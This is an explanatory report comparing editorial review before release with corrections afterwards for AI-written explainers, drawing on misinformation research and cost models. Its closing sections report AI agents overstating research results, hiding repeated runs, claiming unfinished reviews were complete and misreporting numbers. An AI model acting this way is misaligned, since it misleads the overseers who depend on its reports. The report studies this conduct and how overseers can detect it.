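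Walter and Tukachinsky's figure for the influence that remains after a correction, *r* = –.05, converts to a *d* of about 0.10, while Chan and colleagues put the remaining influence at 0.75 or more. The average person who saw the error and its correction would believe the error more strongly than about 54% of people who had never seen it if *d* were 0.10, and more strongly than about 77% if it were 0.75. The figures look further apart than they are because *r* and *d* are different scales, and because people sometimes compare Walter and Tukachinsky's remainder with the 2017 figure for how much corrections helped.

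The findings do conflict, most likely because the two teams combined different experiments. An initial effect of 2.41 or more is very large, and suggests that the people in Chan and colleagues' experiments had little to go on except what the researchers told them. Someone who reads about an invented fire, for example, has no other knowledge of it. An average can also be near zero when results vary widely, because studies where the error lasted may cancel out others where people overcorrected.

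### The dispute over science misinformation

In 2023 Chan and Dolores Albarracín, who had also worked on the 2017 analysis, published a meta-analysis of attempts to debunk misinformation about science, including vaccines and climate change. They concluded that these attempts "were, on average, not successful". That would be bad news for publishers of AI explainers, since many explainers are about science.

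People quote two figures for the average effect of corrections in Chan and Albarracín's meta-analysis. The original figure, *d* = 0.19 from 205 effects in 74 studies, appears in an early draft of a critique, *Corrections are Effective for Science Misinformation*. The published version (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) gives the corrected figure, 0.11 from 245 effects in 75 studies. Chan and Albarracín had found mistakes in how they coded some effects and were correcting their article, according to a footnote in *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025), a post on the research methods blog Data Colada. Neither figure is reliably different from zero, and several papers still quote the old one.

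The dispute is about what the average measures. Chan and Albarracín averaged the two comparisons, counting how much corrections helped as positive and the influence that remained as negative.

If an error raises belief by an amount *M* and a correction removes *c* of it, *M* − *c* remains. The average of *c* and −(*M* − *c*) is *c* − *M*/2, which is zero when the correction removes half of the error's effect. In the example above, a correction that lowered belief from 80 to 50 would score zero, because it removed 30 points and left 30. Simmons compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five still to go would wrongly suggest that the diet had no effect.

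Simmons separated the two kinds of result and found that corrections reduced belief by 0.48, while the remaining influence was 0.39. Taken at face value, these figures mean that corrections removed about 55% of the effect. Butler and colleagues also attribute the null result to pooling two distinct effects.

Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied in the same journal that they had never claimed corrections don't work. Their estimate of how much corrections help is 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. They combined the two comparisons partly because only 28% of the experiments reported both, and they mainly wanted to learn what makes corrections more or less effective.

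There were also signs of publication bias in both directions. Researchers who study corrections seem less likely to publish results where the correction failed, and those who study lasting errors seem less likely to publish results where the error faded. Combining the two kinds of result made the bias much less visible. The bias is a good reason to suspect that 0.39 is too high, but the combined average still doesn't measure whether corrections work.

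The two sides also disagree about how other researchers understood the result. Butler and colleagues counted 18 papers, out of 52, that cited it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect on science misinformation. Chan and Albarracín counted only six, because they left out several papers that called debunking ineffective. In their analysis, "debunking" meant the combined measure. Few readers would make that distinction, so the higher count seems closer to how people understood the result.

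Hu, Lu and Yang (2025) reran the original analysis in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* and confirmed its main results, though with some discrepancies. This is reassuring about the calculation but doesn't resolve the dispute over what should be calculated.

Simmons objects more broadly to all such averages, because a meta-analysis usually includes some bad studies and combines experiments that test quite different things. An average of corrections about vaccines, invented fires and climate change may not describe any of them. Simmons therefore warns against citing even the separate figures of 0.48 and 0.39, and recommends reading the individual studies instead. This seems right about the exact numbers, but most of the evidence indicates that corrections usually help and often leave some of the misinformation's influence in place, a conclusion that doesn't depend on any particular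 average.

The two camps can agree that debunking generally reduces misperceptions but doesn't eliminate them. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, reports this finding. It was published in the same month as the exchange, and Briony Swire-Thompson, one of Albarracín's critics in the dispute, is also an author.

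### Labels before, during and after

One experiment could seem to show that correcting an error after release is better than preventing it. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues showed 2,683 people 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media (*Timing matters when correcting fake news*, 2021). One group saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, another saw it alongside the headline, and a third saw it just after reading and rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

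Tags shown after the headlines reduced misjudgements by 25.3% compared with the control group, and tags shown alongside them reduced misjudgements by 8.6%. Results for tags shown beforehand differed between the two experiments. People who saw them made 6.6% more misjudgements than the control group in the first experiment and 5.7% fewer in the second. The 5.7% reduction is the figure usually given, including in MIT News' *To combat false news, correct after reading*.

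The researchers think a tag works better after someone has judged a headline because it acts as feedback. The person learns whether their judgement was right, and people remember feedback well. Someone who already knows a headline is false may barely read it, and so has less to remember a week later.

Everyone in the experiment saw the false headlines, including the people who got a warning first, whereas pre-release review would have removed them. To compare review with correction, the researchers would have needed another group that saw the false headlines for the first time in the final test. Brashier and colleagues write that people would ideally never see misinformation, since even one exposure makes a false headline seem truer.

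The result is also less striking for errors alone, because the 25.3% figure includes true headlines. On the four-point scale, tags shown afterwards lowered belief in false headlines by 0.12 points and tags shown alongside lowered it by 0.08, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the advantage of waiting came from people believing true headlines more after seeing a "true" tag, which is of little benefit to a publisher correcting an error.

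Every reader in the experiment also got the correction within moments of rating the headline, whereas the false Poilievre quote stayed up for 17 days. Brashier pointed out that the results might differ for people who were scrolling through a news feed and hadn't stopped to judge each headline. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective when time had passed between the error and the correction. So the experiment is a reason to correct errors quickly, and perhaps to put a correction after the claim it refers to, but it isn't a reason to release errors.

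### What makes a correction work

A correction seems to work best when it replaces the false information with something that serves the same purpose. In the warehouse story, that was another cause for the fire. The Times did something similar when it replaced the invented Poilievre quote with a real one, so readers could see both what he had said and what he hadn't. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, describes a meta-analysis which found that fact-checking and alternative explanations modestly reduced conspiracy beliefs.

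Explaining how the error happened doesn't seem to help in the same way. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, compared corrections that blamed an honest mistake, blamed deliberate deception, or only called the information false. They found no evidence that either explanation made the correction more effective. In the warehouse example, what happened in the warehouse matters more to a reader's understanding of the fire than why the police got it wrong. A note that an AI tool invented a quote is still worth publishing, because readers learn something from it about the publisher's methods, but it probably won't do much to remove the quote's influence.

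Detail helps, though the evidence is puzzling. In the 2017 meta-analysis, more detailed corrections reduced belief more but also left more of the misinformation's influence in place. Perhaps researchers wrote longer corrections for errors that were harder to dislodge, or perhaps the detail reminded people of the false story. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who worked on the meta-analysis and directed the Annenberg Public Policy Center, told the center that a bare statement or brief explanation is "largely ineffective". That goes too far, since one-word tags still had an effect a week later in the timing experiment. The consensus statement recommends giving a detailed reason why the claim is wrong.

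The correction should also be clear about how much was wrong. *Fact-Checking* (2020), a meta-analysis of political fact-checks, found an average effect of 0.29 on beliefs, and a weaker effect when fact-checkers refuted only part of a claim or rated it on a scale of truthfulness. The Sacramento Bee's owner described the false accusation in its merged sentence as an "unclear attribution". Given these findings, a correction with that wording probably wouldn't have worked well even if the newspaper had published it.

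According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, there is little evidence that repeating an error in a correction makes people believe it more than before. The only clear demonstration of this effect was in an unpublished study of a flyer about flu vaccine myths. Publishers were once advised not to repeat errors, because repetition makes a false claim feel familiar and familiar claims feel true, but a correction can safely give the false figure next to the right one. Readers need both to know what has changed.

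An editor's time is probably better spent on getting the right information into a correction and publishing it soon than on its exact layout. In *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) tested different formats in four experiments and found that format had only a limited role.

How well a correction works also depends on who made the error. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, which favours a publisher correcting its own explainer over an outside fact-checker. But they worked less well when the misinformation had come from a credible source. In Hey and colleagues' experiment, the credibility of the original source and the credibility of the person correcting it had opposite effects of about the same size, so the two might roughly cancel out when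 a trusted newspaper corrects itself.

Corrections were also less effective when people had seen the error several times. This is a particular problem for AI explainers, because one model can make the same mistake in many of them. In the 2017 analysis, the error kept more of its influence when people had come up with their own reasons for believing it. A reader who has spent ten minutes thinking about why a vaccine might cause a side effect will be harder to correct than one who skimmed the headline.

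Warning people in advance helps a little. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) tested a warning that explained the continued influence effect in detail. People who read it relied less on the false information but still used it. A general reminder that facts aren't always properly checked before release helped even less. Notices on AI products that answers may contain mistakes resemble the general reminder, so they probably don't make later corrections much more effective.

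### How fast a correction fades

Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, measured beliefs before a correction, right after it, and again a week later in one experiment and a month later in the other. They tested three kinds of correction: the false headline repeated and labelled as false, the true version alone and labelled as true, and the labelled false headline followed by the labelled true one.

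All three kinds of correction reduced belief in the false headlines at first. The two that repeated the false headline did about equally well, and the one that gave only the true version did worst. Belief then rose in every group. Corrections that gave both versions worked best after a week and after a month, while those that gave only the false version lost much of their advantage by the end of the month. Even then, people in every group believed the corrected headlines less than uncorrected false ones.

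Whether a correction lasted depended heavily on whether people remembered it. After a month, belief in a headline was still low when people remained certain it had been corrected, but had returned to about its level before the correction when they had lost that certainty. People who remember corrections may also be more careful readers, so memory might not explain the whole difference. But the pattern fits the idea that people remember both the error and the correction at first, then gradually forget the correction.

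Some corrections showed only the true version of a headline. When people failed to notice or remember that a headline had been corrected this way, they rated the false version as truer than they had at the start. This counts against silent edits, which also show only the true version but don't label it as a correction.

People forget corrections, which is also a reason to repeat the important ones. A publisher that gave the wrong age limit for a vaccine could show the correction again when the same reader next opens a page about vaccines. None of these studies tested reminders after a month.

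### Honest mistakes in explainers

Most of this research uses invented events or false stories from social media, while errors in AI explainers are usually wrong details in otherwise accurate text. Some of these differences should make explainers easier to correct. Corrections work better when they fit what the audience already believes, and few people's political identity depends on the number of measurements in a study of radioactive particles. Wrong details also tend to have obvious replacements. Changing "three" to "51" is a complete correction, whereas a person who learns that a company didn't poison the fish still doesn't know what did.

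Other differences make explainers harder to correct. People read explainers to learn about a subject, so they may be less able to judge the error and have more reason to trust the text. They also draw further conclusions from what they learn. A researcher who dismissed Williams-Hoffman's study because of the wrong number may later remember dismissing it but not why, so a correction to the number might not prompt them to reconsider the study.

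The warehouse experiments suggest that errors about causes will matter most in an explainer. The paint and gas kept influencing people when they seemed to explain the fire, but had much less influence when they were just in a shop across the street. A wrong date for a council meeting probably has little lasting effect once corrected, but a wrong cause for a disease outbreak or a false statement about who was responsible for an accident could influence how people understand the rest of the piece. Editors with limited time could check those claims first and correct them in the most detail.

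The retraction by the Canadian broadcaster CBC is closer to a corrected explainer than the warehouse fire is, because a real news organisation took back its own story. Few people who saw the retraction still believed the claim, but the researchers questioned them only minutes later and asked directly whether the story was accurate. In the warehouse experiments, few people named the false cause when asked directly, but many still reasoned from it. The CBC story may likewise have kept influencing more people than the few who still called it accurate.

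### Corrections from AI

AI can also write and deliver corrections, and people seem willing to accept them. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, corrections on social media were equally effective whether they appeared to come from an algorithm or from another user. That research predates chatbots that people can argue with, which can do much more than attach a notice.

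The best evidence on chatbots concerns conspiracy theories. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. This effect was much more durable than that of the corrections in Wahlheim and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the chatbot could answer each person's own reasons for believing the theory. In the 2017 meta-analysis, people's own reasons for believing misinformation made it last.

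In a 2025 experiment, Esther Boissin and colleagues had 955 people talk to an AI, telling some that it was an AI and others that it was a human expert. The conversations reduced belief by about the same amount in both groups, so the facts and arguments seem to matter more than whether people think a machine is presenting them.

AI corrections that are wrong or uncertain can also mislead people. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues reported in 2024 that ChatGPT's fact-checks correctly identified about 90% of false headlines but didn't make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when its fact-check was uncertain. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but a publisher that lets AI write its corrections still needs to know how often those corrections are wrong, because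 readers may be unable to tell.

The good ratings for AI-written Community Notes show that raters approved of them, but not what readers believed afterwards.

Experiments in which an AI system corrects its own mistake are hard to find. In research on other sources, corrections work better when they come from whoever made the error and when people find the corrector credible. A chatbot correcting itself meets the first condition, but it may seem less credible after admitting that it invented a quote. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot could raise the error with the same user the next time they talk, explain what was wrong, and ask whether the user had relied on it.

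## A worked comparison of the two practices

This section compares review and correction by counting the false beliefs each leaves readers with. Most of the inputs are rough estimates, so the exact totals matter less than which inputs change the answer.

### The formula

Suppose a draft contains *e* errors, *N* people will read it, and everyone who reads an error believes it. Without review or corrections, the draft produces *eN* false beliefs. For example, two errors and 10,000 readers produce 20,000 false beliefs.

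If reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors before release, and the publisher corrects nothing afterwards, the number left is

*eN*(1 − *c*).

Now take a publisher that doesn't review but corrects a share *d* of its errors. The errors it never corrects mislead all *N* readers. For each error it does correct, a share *f* of the readers come before the fix. A share *r* of those early readers later see the correction, which removes a share *b* of their false belief. A corrected error therefore still leaves *fN*(1 − *rb*) false beliefs, counting two people who half-believe it as one. Over all the errors, correction alone leaves

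*eN*[1 − *d* + *df*(1 − *rb*)].

Review alone does better when

*c* > *d*[1 − *f*(1 − *rb*)].

The number of errors and the size of the audience cancel out, so they don't affect which practice leaves fewer false beliefs. The right-hand side can never be larger than *d*, so if reviewers catch 50% of errors and the publisher would only ever correct 40%, review leaves fewer false beliefs however fast the corrections are.

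### Three cases

The inputs below are illustrative. In every row, 20% of the early readers see the correction, and it removes half of their false belief.

| Case | Correction rate (*d*) | Readers before the fix (*f*) | False beliefs left by correction alone, per error and 10,000 readers | Review does better if it catches more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper that rarely corrects | 2% | 70% | 9,926 | 0.7% |
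| Breaking news, nearly all errors corrected | 90% | 70% | 6,670 | 33% |
| Reference page read for years | 90% | 10% | 1,810 | 82% |

The 2% is the share of flawed newspaper stories that Maier found had been corrected. At that rate, almost any review before release does better than correction afterward, even if the corrections are instant. If a newspaper corrected 19% of the errors that mattered, reviewers would still only need to catch 7%.

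The two practices are more closely matched for breaking news. Physicians who checked AI-written replies to patients caught about a third of the faulty ones, which is roughly the rate at which review would do as well as correction. Carefully comparing an explainer with its source would probably work better than correcting it after release, but a quick read might not.

The answer depends on how soon people read the news. On Al Jazeera's website, the average news article got half its visits within eight hours and the average in-depth article within 20, according to *Characterizing the Life Cycle of Online News Stories Using Social Media Reactions* (2013). Pew Research Center's *Long-Form Reading Shows Signs of Life in Our Mobile News World* found that 82% of cellphone users' visits to short articles began within two days of publication. But in the data for *To Post or Not to Post* (2018), only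 48% of an average news article's visits over 30 days came in the first three. A fix after two or three days could therefore miss from half to four-fifths of the readers. With the other breaking-news inputs unchanged, review would need a catch rate of 51% if the fix missed half the readers and 24% if it missed four-fifths.

Correcting a story sooner also helps more than showing the correction to more of its early readers. If every early reader of the breaking-news story saw the correction, instead of one in five, correction alone would leave 4,150 false beliefs. If the publisher halved the share of people who read the story before the fix, 3,835 would remain. Halving that share is hard, but reaching every early reader is close to impossible.

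Community Notes on X are an example of correction that is both rare and slow. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that 91% of posts with a proposed note never got one that was rated helpful, and an estimate that a post has typically reached 80% of its audience by the time a note appears. With those figures, review before release would need to catch only 2.5% of errors to do as well. If 63% of the views come before the note, as the data from Slaughter and colleagues imply, it would need to catch 4%. Some of the posts weren't misleading, so the true correction rate is higher than 9%, but probably not by enough to change the result. However, nobody could review every post on X before it appears.

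For the reference page, reviewers would have to catch 82% of errors, a rate they have mostly reached only when the errors were visible in the text itself. This page is the best case for releasing first, but that depends on the publisher eventually correcting 90% of its errors. If few of the page's readers know the subject and the correction rate is 40%, reviewers would need to catch only 36%.

### Doing both

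A publisher doesn't have to choose. If it reviews and then corrects, the simplest estimate multiplies the two results:

*eN*(1 − *c*)[1 − *d* + *df*(1 − *rb*)].

If reviewers catch half of the errors on the reference page, review alone would leave 5,000 false beliefs per original error, far more than the 1,810 left by correction alone. Doing both would leave about 905, so review can be worth adding even where it is less effective than correction.

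Multiplying by (1 − *c*) assumes that the errors reviewers miss are as easy to find later as the ones they catch, which is probably too optimistic. For example, half of a publisher's errors might be obvious and half plausible. Editors catch 80% of the obvious errors and 20% of the plausible ones, and the publisher later corrects 90% of the remaining obvious errors and 30% of the remaining plausible ones. Averaged over all the errors, editors catch 50% and the correction rate is 60%, so multiplying suggests that 20% of errors escape both. The actual figure is 29%. Most of the errors that editors miss are plausible ones, which readers also tend to miss, so the correction rate for errors that escape review is 42% rather than 60%.

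Software engineers have the same problem when they check a program twice. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) show in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that repeating one kind of check finds fewer faults than independence would predict, unless every fault is equally hard to find. If a check misses fault *i* with probability *θᵢ*, two runs both miss it with probability *θᵢ*². The average of *θᵢ*² over all faults exceeds the square of the average *θᵢ* by the variance of *θᵢ*.

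In the researchers' example, students looked for 16 planted faults in railway signalling programs. Those who read the code missed 43% of the faults on average, and those who ran tests missed 48%. If every fault had been equally hard to find, two rounds of reading would miss 18%, but the estimate from the actual faults is 24%. One round of each would miss only 19%, even though testing was the weaker method, because some faults that were hard to see in the code were easy to find with a test.

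A reader who has only the text of an explainer checks it much as a second editor would. Someone the explainer describes can also test it against things the editor doesn't know. The extreme case is an error that arises when the facts change, which only a later check can find.

### When one more review is worth it

Let *m* stand for 1 − *d* + *df*(1 − *rb*), the share of false beliefs that would remain if the publisher only corrected. Reviewing one more explainer then prevents *eNcm* false beliefs. If each does harm *h*, the review costs *K*, and readers lose *w* each on average by getting the explainer later, the review is worth doing when

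*eNcmh* > *K* + *Nw*.

Suppose a news summary has 2,000 readers and a one in four chance of containing an error. With the breaking-news inputs, a reviewer who catches half of the errors prevents about 167 false beliefs per summary on average. If the check takes four minutes and staff time costs $60 an hour, review costs 2.4 cents for each false belief prevented. If only one summary in 100 contained an error, it would cost 60 cents.

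The same check on a chatbot answer that only one person will read, and that nobody would correct, prevents an eighth of a false belief on average. That works out to $32 per false belief prevented, a cost that few answers would justify.

A large audience spreads the cost of the reviewer's time, but it doesn't reduce the harm that delay does to each reader. In the news example, *ecm* is about 0.083. Even if the reviewer worked for free, review would be worthwhile only if a false belief did a reader at least 12 times as much harm as waiting. That seems likely for a summary of a court case that arrives ten minutes late, but not for an evacuation notice. For a reference page with steady traffic over five years, a day's delay affects only about one reader in 1,800, so it hardly matters unless the first day is unusually important.

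Factories use a simpler version of this rule. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it with examples from the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming. A factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts is higher than the cost of inspecting one divided by the cost of letting a defective one through, and inspect none otherwise. A television maker paid 30 cents to test each circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to repair later, so testing made sense only if more than 1% were bad. Only 0.015% were, but the company tested them all and wasted $17.76 per television. In a department store, a 25-cent check could prevent a $500 mistake, and one transaction in 1,000 contained such a mistake, so checking every transaction saved money.

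Deming's rule assumes that inspection finds every defect. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, the break-even error rate doubles. The rule also suggests that if a publisher's summaries are all equally risky and equally widely read, the publisher should review all of them or none, apart from a sample to check that the error rate hasn't changed. Reviewing only some makes sense when the publisher can tell which ones are riskier or more widely read.

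Software companies often release first because they can write one patch and send it to every customer for almost nothing. *Sell First, Fix Later* models this choice and shows that the larger the market, the more reason a company has to release a buggier product early and fix it later. This reasoning applies only partly to text, because a patch repairs the copy a customer already has, while a corrected page doesn't help a reader who never returns to it.

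### Rules in advance or liability afterwards

The formula treats the catch rate and the correction rate as fixed, but both depend on how much a publisher spends on them. Economists have studied a similar problem with accidents, where a government can require precautions in advance or make people pay for the harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identifies four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

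Liability costs less to enforce than regulation because nobody has to investigate until something goes wrong. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, gives the example of a restaurant that can reduce its risk of fire from 4% to 1% by installing sprinklers for $2,000. A fire would do $100,000 of harm, and each check for sprinklers costs $500. Checking only after a fire reduces the average cost to $5 per restaurant, since only 1% of restaurants with sprinklers have a fire. Owners still install sprinklers because without them they would expect to pay $4,000 in damages.

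This is a good argument for investigating explainers only after a complaint, provided that people notice the harm. Everyone notices a fire, but an invented quote that readers believe is much easier to overlook. If victims sued over only 2% of fires, a restaurant without sprinklers would expect to pay $80, and its owner would have no financial reason to spend $2,000 on them. The chance of a lawsuit would have to be over 50% for sprinklers to pay for themselves.

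Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, compares the two formally. Someone who spends *x* on care has an accident with probability *p*(*x*), which does harm *h*. The socially optimal level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But if victims sue with probability *q* and the person has assets *y*, that person will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*q* min(*h*, *y*) instead, and so will take too little care whenever they might escape a lawsuit or couldn't pay in full. Regulation avoids that problem, but a regulator who can't see how much harm each person might do has to set one standard for everyone, which is too strict for some and too lax for others.

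In Shavell's numerical example, possible harms range from $10,000 to $100,000. Liability works better than regulation when people have $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of being sued, but regulation works better when they have $60,000 and a 50% chance. In the first case, using both works better than using liability alone. The required spending on care can then fall from about $86 to $76, because the threat of a lawsuit makes those who could do the most harm spend more than the minimum.

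Publishing AI explainers has features of both situations. Publishers know much better than a regulator which pieces are risky, and this favours holding them responsible afterwards. But readers rarely trace a false belief to its source, and the harm to each reader is usually too small to sue over, which favours a rule in advance. A published correction is also a weaker incentive than liability, because the publisher loses some trust but doesn't pay for the harm. Shavell's argument therefore supports a modest minimum of checking before release, with consequences for serious errors found later, rather than the same full review for every explainer.

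### What the formula leaves out

The basic formula gives a wrong job title the same weight as a false accusation of a crime. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software, where a method that finds many small faults may improve reliability very little. A publisher should therefore use the catch and correction rates for its serious errors, if it can estimate them, and weight each error by its harm.

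A correction can't help someone who has already taken the wrong dose of a drug. This barely changes the comparison for breaking news, because so few early readers see the correction. Even if corrections removed no false beliefs, review would need to catch 27% of errors instead of 33%. Harm that can't be undone matters more in the cost condition, where it makes *h* larger.

Copies make a bigger difference. Wagner's *A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (2006) includes them in a cost model for software, where one mistake in the requirements can cause several more in the design and the code. Suppose other websites copy an error before the publisher fixes it, and nobody corrects the copies. If the copies add 2,000 readers to the page's 10,000, the catch rate that review needs falls from 82% to 68%.

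The formula also leaves out the trust a publisher loses when it corrects itself or when someone else exposes the error. *Changing a View Is Not Amending a Record* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Stoeckel and colleagues, which found that corrections from other social media users can make both true and false news seem less accurate. Finally, the formula treats every change as right, but an editor can delete a true sentence before release, and a publisher can replace a correct figure with a wrong one afterwards.

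## What this means for AI systems that inform the public and their overseers

Neither practice works well for chatbot answers. Nobody can review an answer before the user reads it, and by the time anyone finds an error, the only reader has usually moved on. Because every reader sees the answer before it is corrected, corrections remove a share *d* × *r* × *b* of the false beliefs, where, as in the worked comparison, *d* is the correction rate, *r* is the correction reach, and *b* is the share of a false belief that a correction removes.

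Fixing the model helps people who ask later, but for those who already have the wrong answer, *r* is close to zero unless the company contacts them. An AI company could do that far more easily than a newspaper because it usually knows who asked. Suppose it reached 90% of the people affected, and each notice removed half of the false belief. Correcting half of all errors would then remove 22.5% of the false beliefs. Correcting 2% of errors, which matches the share of flawed stories that newspapers corrected in Maier's count, would remove 0.9%.

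### Telling people that an answer was wrong

Suppose a user reports that a chatbot gives the wrong age limit for a vaccine. The company would confirm the error. It would then search its stored conversations for the same wrong limit, have a person check some of the matches, and send everyone affected a short notice with the right limit and a link to the old answer.

No major chatbot company appears to issue corrections to users for factual errors in its chatbot's answers. Users can typically flag a bad answer with a button, and the company may use the flag to improve later models. But users don't normally learn what came of their report, and other people who got the same answer aren't told about the problem.

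Companies can search millions of conversations. After a problem in its security testing in 2026, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from its testing, training and other work. A simple filter for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A wrong age limit would be harder to find than a web address, because a chatbot can phrase it in many ways.

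False matches are a bigger worry. Arora and colleagues' system for matching false claims across social networks was right 72.6% of the time. At that accuracy, about 2,700 of every 10,000 unchecked notices would go to people whose answer was fine. Privacy is another obstacle. Some people delete their chats, and someone who once asked about a symptom may not want a company to bring it up again. Notices therefore probably make sense only for errors that could do real harm, such as wrong doses, missed legal deadlines or false accusations.

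A podcast app that keeps a record of what it played to whom wouldn't need to search for matches.

A company also has to learn of an error before it can correct it, and chat may make users less likely to notice one. In a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Tools for verifying the answers made people more sceptical.

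### Whether a fix changes later answers

The right fix depends on where the error came from. KampaignLab's *Keeping AI Accurate About Your Brand* (2026), a marketing guide, traces wrong answers either to a web page the chatbot retrieved or to patterns the model learned in training. Correcting the page can change the answer once the chatbot retrieves the new version, and Everything-PR's *When an AI Tool Gets a Fact Wrong About a Client* (2026) advises public relations teams on how to make such corrections. But if the model learned the error in training, a corrected page helps only when the chatbot retrieves it.

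Two complaints by the Austrian privacy group noyb illustrate the difference. In 2024 noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could only block information about the person. In 2025 noyb complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of his children. By then ChatGPT was searching the web when users asked about people, and it no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

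Researchers have also tried to change single facts inside a model. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues found that the methods of the time often failed to update other facts that followed from the change. A model might correctly name a company's new chief executive but still give the old one's name when asked who runs the parent of that company's largest subsidiary. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. This fits Gracia's experiment with EU law, in which models did best when labels showed which version was the correction.

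Companies can't accept every correction a user offers. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London, in which researchers challenged 15 models on correct climate answers. Under repeated pressure, every model eventually accepted a false claim. But pushing back can help when a conversation has gone wrong. Illingworth's *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That* (2026) summarises a Stanford analysis of 249,834 conversations, about half of which ran into some kind of trouble. Challenging the model's reasoning was productive 81.5% of the time. The trouble included vague requests as well as false answers, so this figure isn't the rate at which facts were corrected. A correction made within one conversation also reaches only that user.

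Businesses have a growing legal reason to care about wrong answers, because courts are holding them responsible for what their chatbots tell customers, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The chatbot had linked to the correct rules on the airline's website, but the passenger had already bought the tickets.

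### Errors in AI-written reports to overseers

Overseers, including company managers, outside evaluators and regulators, decide whether to release, restrict or stop an AI system. None of them can review everything a system did, so they rely on summaries, test reports and accounts of incidents, some of which AI now writes. Even if a false test report misleads only five overseers, their decision may affect millions of people.

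In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that two leading models had overstated the results of their own research. The group gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of training a model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It then compared their results with a recent human method that neither had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

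Both models' write-ups implied more success than that. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets a useless method look good by luck. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs averages about 1.5 points above the method's true mean. Both models knew this, according to their transcripts, and Fable 5 even noted that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". But its write-up referred to these repeats only briefly, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out altogether.

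The write-ups also made old ideas look new, mostly by leaving out where they came from. Owen and Bye say the descriptions weren't directly untrue, so a reviewer who checked each sentence against the data could approve all of them. The group's researchers had to check every result themselves, which reduces the value of having AI do the work. This was one task, so it can't show how often AI reports are misleading.

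Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring a rate in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models five review jobs, including a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release, and compared each final report with a log of what the model had read. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the model read nothing from at least one file it was supposed to review. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the model claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap.

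About 55% of all the reports were misleading about what the model had read. If an overseer threw out the reports that admitted a gap, that share would rise to about 63%.

Models that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, while models that had read something from every file missed 32.4%. However, the researchers designed these jobs to require thorough reading because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so models may well report more honestly on shorter jobs.

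A number can also be real but describe the wrong thing. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numerical claims in research papers written by AI agents. The papers came from a benchmark in which only 21 of 135 submissions passed an integrity check. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only checked whether a number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87–95% of these misplaced numbers.

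The researchers wrote a program that uses the words around a number to work out which result the number should match. People confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers that the program certified. But it certified only 23% of the claims, and most of the ones it couldn't certify were fine. An overseer could use such a program to decide which numbers a person still needs to trace, but shouldn't treat a failed match as an error.

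Telling one AI agent to check the work of others can help. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study from July 2026, found five cases in which agents invented or misreported results for a larger project. The agent in charge, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft. However, the researchers could count only the errors that they or the agents noticed.

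### How Anthropic has corrected its safety reports

AI companies publish system cards and risk reports describing how they tested a model and how dangerous they think it is. Anthropic puts a dated list of changes at the front of several of these, so its corrections are easy to document.

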